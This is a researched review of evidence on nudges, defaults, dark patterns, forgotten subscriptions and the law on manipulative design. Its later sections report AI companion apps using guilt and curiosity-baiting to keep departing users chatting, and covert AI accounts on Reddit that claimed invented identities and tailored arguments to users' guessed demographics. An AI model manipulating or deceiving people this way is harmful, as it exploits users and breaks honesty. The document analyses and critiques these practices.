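Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average Cohen's d of 0.43. They found a moderate bias towards positive results but largely did not account for it in their later analyses. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data by combining several models of publication bias, giving most weight to those that fit best. This reduced the average to 0.04, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.00 to 0.14. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used a different correction and estimated an average effect of about zero.

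| Kind of nudge | Average d before correction | After correction (Maier and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Information, such as clearer labels | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Structure, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) |
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) |

The title of the reanalysis is more definite than its results. Across all nudges, the data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as an average above zero. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study, the average rose to 0.11, with weak evidence that it was above zero. They also found that effects varied within every domain except finance, so some nudges may work even in domains where the average effect is zero.

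Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects to both corrections because they assume that the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, about half the true effects are negative. Since 91 per cent of the effects in the data are positive, the models imply that many nudges backfired and nobody published the results. A lopsided distribution would also fit, with most nudges doing little, a few doing a lot and hardly any backfiring. The data don't show which is right. Neither does the post's own estimate of 0.37, which is inflated because it covers only nudges with positive results.

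*Emotion Beyond Bias* summarises a later synthesis of 14 meta-analyses in which the average depended heavily on the choice of correction. It was 0.27 without correction, 0.29 with one method and 0.004 with another. The blog Data Colada doubts that such averages mean anything, since they combine results that nobody can sensibly compare.

An average effect near zero offers people little protection against a company that wants to exploit them and can test many designs. A government that picks a nudge from a textbook can expect roughly the average effect, but the company can keep only the designs that work, so the spread of effects matters more to it than the average. Replication Index calculates that the model that gives an average of 0.04 also implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between true effects. If those effects follow a bell curve, one nudge in ten would have an effect above 0.42,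 about as high as the original average. These nudges come from very different settings, and designs for a single web page would probably vary less.

### Every trial, published or not

The best way round publication bias is to collect every trial, whatever it found. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, did this for two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to public services, and compared their trials with published academic ones. Most of the sample details below come from the working-paper version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020):

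| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| People | 505,337 | over 23 million |
| Median group size | 484 | 10,006 |
| Took the action without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average effect of a nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication explains about 70 per cent of the gap between the average effect in academic trials (8.7 percentage points) and in nudge units' trials (1.4 points). Publication bias inflates the results of small trials most, and a typical academic trial could reliably detect only an effect of 6.3 points or more. Most of the rest of the gap comes from differences between the nudges. Academics more often used personal contact, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails.

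*Meaningless Means #2* (2022), a second Data Colada post, makes the same criticism, using the academic average of 8.7 points as its example. The 1.4-point average also combines unlike things, but no one selected its trials for success, and it is the best available guide to what an ordinary official letter achieves.

The nudge-unit trials are a less reliable guide to what a company could achieve. The units could rarely change defaults, and DellaVigna and Linos left out the one trial that did. They also averaged over every version tested, whereas an organisation would adopt only the best. But the trials may also overstate what a company could achieve, because many of the nudges asked for something that people had no reason to refuse, such as renewing a contribution to their own savings. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites evidence that a nudge works better when the person already wanted the option.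 If that holds generally, pushing people against their own interests should be harder than these trials suggest.

### Defaults

A default is the option people get if they do nothing. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 people to compare opt-in forms with opt-out forms. The average effect (Cohen's d) was 0.68. For yes-or-no choices, the default changed what about 27 per cent of people chose, nearly twenty times the average effect of a nudge-unit letter.

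The tests for publication bias were reassuring, and one even suggested that the missing studies had found larger effects. However, Jachimowicz and colleagues warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary as much as these did. Ten of the 58 results were not significant, and two were in the opposite direction. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, another meta-analysis, estimates the effect of defaults at 0.58, with a plausible range from 0.17 to 1.00. The corrected average for structural nudges in the table above is lower, but that category includes more than defaults and its interval is very wide. Defaults probably work better than other nudges, but how much better is uncertain.

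Defaults seem to work best on consumer decisions, and when people take the default as a recommendation or as what they already have. Websites can take advantage of this. Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* describes a test by Chile's consumer agency, with over 70,000 people, in which changing the default on a cookie notice raised the share of people who refused tracking by 86 percentage points. Most visitors just want the notice gone, so they accept whatever removes it.

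The effect of defaults can shrink greatly when people have more at stake and more than one chance to change their minds. American employers often enrol new staff in a pension plan unless they opt out, and some then raise the contribution every year. Extrapolating from employees' first year suggests that such policies raise saving by 2.6 per cent of income. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) compared 62,430 employees who joined nine firms just after the firms introduced such a policy with 55,937 who joined just before, and estimated the long-run effect at 0.6 per cent of income.

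Much of the difference comes from what employees did later. Those who had not been enrolled caught up by raising their own contributions. At 21 firms with automatic increases, only 43 per cent of employees accepted the first one. Many left their jobs before they had earned the employer's full contribution, and those who left took out 42 per cent of the money in their accounts. Nine firms is a small sample, but data from much larger pension providers show the same losses.

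People do undo defaults that don't suit them, which gives them some protection against exploitation. How much depends on whether they can also recover the money they lost. An employee who didn't want to save can withdraw the money, sometimes at a cost. A customer who cancels an unwanted subscription usually stops only future payments, and the company keeps the earlier ones.

### One point among 100 million people

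A design that raises acceptance from 10 to 11 per cent has little effect on any one person's chance of accepting, but if 100 million people see it, a million more accept. Whether that is a serious harm depends on how much those extra people lose by accepting. If the offer suits them as well as the alternative, they lose nothing. If each loses $1, the total is $1 million. If each loses $50, the total is $50 million, although the average over everyone who saw the design is only 50 cents.

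An average like that doesn't show who bears the loss. Ninety-nine people in a hundred decide as they would have anyway, and the whole loss falls on the other one. If that person usually has little money or little experience of the product, a small average effect can matter a lot.

Organisations with large numbers of users can also detect small effects easily. In 2013 the British government tested eight versions of a page that invited people to become organ donors after they renewed their vehicle tax. Deceptive Design reports that over a million people took part. The sign-up rate was 2.3 per cent on the plain page and 3.2 per cent on the most successful one, which asked visitors whether they would accept a transplant if they needed one. With about 125,000 visitors per version, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.15 percentage points between two pages, so the 0.9-point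 difference was not just luck. This example was not exploitative, but a company can use the same method to test misleading pages.

An experimenter needs about 15,000 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 10 to 11 per cent. A big platform could recruit them within minutes. The typical academic trial in DellaVigna and Linos's sample had 484 people per group and would usually have missed the effect. A company can therefore know that a design changes its customers' behaviour while outside researchers who test the same design on their own volunteers find no effect.

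Tests of this kind can lead a company to exploit people without anyone intending to. Deceptive Design argues that once a test shows one version to be more profitable, the business is likely to adopt it without asking whether customers understood what they were agreeing to. A person chooses the version here, not a learned system, but the result is much like training by reward. A program that writes and tests its own versions would do the same thing faster.

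### Dark patterns

A dark pattern is an interface design that leads users to choices they would not otherwise make, to the operator's benefit. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz (2021) measured the effect of such designs in randomised experiments with large samples of Americans. In the first, participants filled in a survey about privacy and then learned that they would be signed up for an identity-protection service, free at first and then with a monthly fee. They believed the offer was real, and the researchers randomly varied how hard it was to refuse:

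| Design | Accepted the service |
|---|---|
| A plain choice to accept or decline | 11.3% |
| Mild: "recommended" button, declining takes extra steps | 25.8% |
| Aggressive: further screens, forced waiting and a confusing question | 41.9% |

The mild version added 14.5 points, about ten times the effect of the average government nudge. The difference is partly because the mild version makes one of the options harder to reach, which a nudge in the strict sense doesn't do. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* likewise reports a fairly large effect for making an option inconvenient (0.67), though the estimate rests on five results and could plausibly be anything from 0.14 to 1.19.

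Luguri and Strahilevitz found that people with less education were more likely to give in to mild dark patterns. Aggressive dark patterns made people angry and led more of them to leave. The mild ones did not, so a company that wants to keep its customers has reason to prefer them. A higher monthly price did not significantly reduce acceptance, which suggests that people were not weighing up the offer.

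This is unusually good evidence of steering, because it compares the designs with a plain choice rather than with an even split or another form of persuasion. It is weaker evidence of financial loss, because nobody paid anything and some participants would presumably have cancelled before the free period ended. Two law researchers wrote the designs by hand, without a learned system, using tricks already common on the web. A program that could test thousands of variations would start from those designs.

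### Subscriptions that people forget

*Selling Subscriptions*, by Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney, uses data from a large card network to study how much money inertia brings in for popular services that renew automatically. When a bank replaces a customer's card, the old number can stop working, and she then has to decide whether to enter the new one and keep the service, a decision she could otherwise put off. Cancellations jumped in the months when cards were replaced, which suggests that many people had been paying for something they no longer wanted enough to renew.

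Einav and colleagues used the size of the jump to estimate how much more the sellers earned than they would have from customers who were always attentive. The estimates ranged from 14 per cent to over 200 per cent, depending on the service.

Such figures are plausible. Suppose a subscriber wants a service for five months, and after that has a one-in-five chance before each payment of noticing the charge and cancelling. On average, she makes four unwanted payments, so the company earns 80 per cent more from her than if she had cancelled at once. At $10 a month, she loses an average of $40.

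Cards were not replaced at random, but banks mostly replace them for reasons unrelated to a streaming service, so the comparison is fair. The main doubt is about how to interpret a lapse. Some people who fail to enter a new card number still want the service and haven't got round to it. In those cases inertia costs the company revenue, and the estimate is too high. The extra revenue is also not entirely a loss to customers. If competition for new subscribers lowers the opening price, attentive customers get some of the money, as the aware hotel guests did in the model of hidden fees.

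Of all the field evidence, this comes closest to showing that people lose real money through a predictable habit. A company can exploit the habit just by making renewal automatic, without AI, a steering algorithm or predictions about individuals.

### Companion apps at the moment of goodbye

There is much less evidence on AI products already in use. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied apps in which people chat with an artificial friend or partner. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, which is when a company that depends on users' attention has most to gain from one more message.

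The researchers collected the replies to 1,200 farewells in six of the most popular apps. They classified 43 per cent of the replies as manipulative in the first version of the paper and 37 per cent in a later version. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving. Others hinted at something interesting the user would miss, ignored the goodbye, or described the character as holding on to the user. One of the six apps, designed for well-being, produced no such replies.

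The team then ran experiments in which 3,300 American adults chatted with an AI companion and received either a manipulative or a neutral reply when they said goodbye. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Most people who get a neutral reply simply leave, so even the largest increase may amount to only a few messages.

People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment, which makes it harder to argue that the app merely offered them more of what they liked. Some may have been trying to be polite or to object. The same tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the character sounded needy or controlling. Hinting at something interesting caused less resentment, so a company that measured both effects would presumably choose that tactic.

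The collection of farewells shows that real products send such messages, and the experiments show that the messages keep people talking. Neither shows that regular users are worse off. The participants in the experiments had no history with the character. A lonely person who has talked to it every night for a year might be much easier to keep talking, or might have learned to ignore the messages. The origin of the behaviour is also unclear. A designer could have written it into the chatbot's instructions, training on engagement could have produced it, or the model could have picked it up from fiction in which lovers don't like to part.

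### Covert agents on Reddit

The other record comes from an unethical experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich let AI accounts argue with people there without telling the forum's users or moderators. Some accounts used an invented life story, such as a career as a trauma counsellor, and some used arguments tailored to the age, sex, ethnicity and politics that another model had guessed from a person's earlier posts. After the moderators made the experiment public, Reddit banned the accounts, the researchers withdrew their draft paper, and Reddit allowed the moderators to release the accounts' comments.

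Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of these comments. They had a language model mark each one for claims about identity, appeals to authority and eight kinds of biased reasoning:

| Feature | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with or corrected the other person | 93.3% |
| Cited an outside source | 74.8% |
| Claimed personal experience | 64.7% |
| Claimed an identity for the writer | 42.9% |
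| Treated a vivid case as evidence that something is common | 43.8% |
| Judged likelihood by resemblance to a stereotype or typical case | 40.5% |
| Dismissed or suppressed contrary evidence | 24.4% |
| Ignored a known base rate | 1.4% |

The invented experience is the clearest wrong, because it gave readers a false reason to trust the writer. Citing outside sources is different, because good arguments usually include citations. The numbers alone don't show whether a citation was sound or misleading.

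The bias figures need more caution than Jaidka and Ahmed give them. They describe confirmation bias as especially prevalent, but by their own count it ranks fifth of the eight biases, appearing in about a quarter of comments. More important, the model labelled biased reasoning in the comments themselves, and a comment can generalise from one plumber to all plumbers without convincing anyone who reads it. Two human raters agreed with the model on the bias labels about 95 per cent of the time. Jaidka and Ahmed call this an upper limit because they had used the same examples to improve their instructions.

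An audit like this can establish what a system did, including how often it made false claims about itself in public and to what sort of people. It can't establish that the tactics worked, or even that they were unusual, without a comparison. If people arguing in the same threads also relied on vivid examples in 44 per cent of their comments, the agents were only imitating the forum. Jaidka and Ahmed do compare the agents with earlier studies of human comments on r/ChangeMyView, in which most comments made no claim to authority. But those studies covered other threads, and differences in topic or coding could account for some of the gap. Jaidka and Ahmed acknowledge that a comparison with human comments in the same threads has yet to be done.

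Testing whether the tactics changed minds would require randomly assigning readers to see the same argument with or without the invented counsellor. The Zurich team assigned its agents different strategies, but the released archive doesn't record which strategy each comment used. The team's withdrawn draft claimed that the agents won people over three to six times as often as human commenters did. Even if that is right, it is consistent with other evidence on chatbots, in which persuasion seems to come mostly from fast, plentiful information. The agents also had an advantage because the software wrote sixteen replies to each post and had another model choose the best, which few people would bother to do.

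### What the law requires someone to prove

European and American law treat manipulative design differently, and the difference decides which of these studies would count as evidence. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. It bans a manipulative AI system only if all of the following are true:

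- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, people take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

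A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It too applies only where there is distorted behaviour and significant harm. Loss aversion and present bias don't obviously count as such vulnerabilities, because nearly everyone has them to some degree.

The European Commission published guidelines in the same month, though they don't bind the courts. Under the guidelines, a system can fall under the ban even if the company did not intend the manipulation. The system may have picked up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learned them during training because they won approval from human raters. This covers the kind of behaviour that Williams and colleagues produced in simulation. The guidelines also allow persuasion that is open about its aims and respects people's ability to decide for themselves.

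Experiments can establish a design's effect on a population, but almost never its effect on a particular person. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, about 258 people in every 1,000 accepted the service under the mild design, compared with 113 when given a plain choice. Roughly 145 of the 258 therefore accepted because of the design, but nobody can tell which 145. A regulator can work with the population effect, but someone suing for her own loss needs evidence that the design changed her decision.

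Significant harm is the bigger obstacle. Keeping someone on a companion app for five more minutes does them very little harm. Under the Act's preamble, harm can build up over time, so a year of such evenings might qualify, but showing this would require a study that followed users for that long, which De Freitas and colleagues did not do. A large platform could also cause a million people to lose $1 each, and it is less clear how the test treats such a loss. Harm to a group can count, but the most obvious examples involve serious damage to someone's health or finances.

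Older European rules require less. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans practices that distort the decisions of the average consumer, or of the average member of a vulnerable group, and doesn't require proof of significant harm. The Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users, except where the directive or data-protection law already applies. Both laws also cover designs that don't use AI.

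American regulators mostly rely on consumer law that never mentions bias. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Small losses to many people can count as substantial injury. For subscriptions sold online, a separate law requires companies to disclose the terms clearly, get informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to cancel. To win such a case, the Commission has to show what was on the screen but doesn't have to prove what the customer was thinking.

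The biggest recent case was brought under that law. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the Commission's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to leave. The Commission had complained of a cancellation process with four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. The settlement included $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers, or about $43 each, an amount few of them would have gone to court over. Amazon did not admit wrongdoing, so the settlement does not prove what any customer lost. Private claims have led to smaller settlements, such as the $56 million one with the weight-loss app Noom that Deceptive Design mentions.

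None of these cases depended on showing that a system had learned to exploit people. The Commission has begun to look at such systems. Also in September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they make money from users' engagement. The Commission was not accusing the companies of wrongdoing, but their internal tests would be better evidence than anything outsiders have been able to collect.

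The EU may close some of the gap between its rules with a Digital Fairness Act, which would target dark patterns, addictive design, subscriptions that are hard to cancel and personalised offers that exploit people's weaknesses. A 2024 Commission review estimated that unfair online practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year, or about €18 per EU resident. The Commission held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026 in its work programme. The proposal would become law only after the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text, which often takes more than a year, and companies usually get further time to comply.
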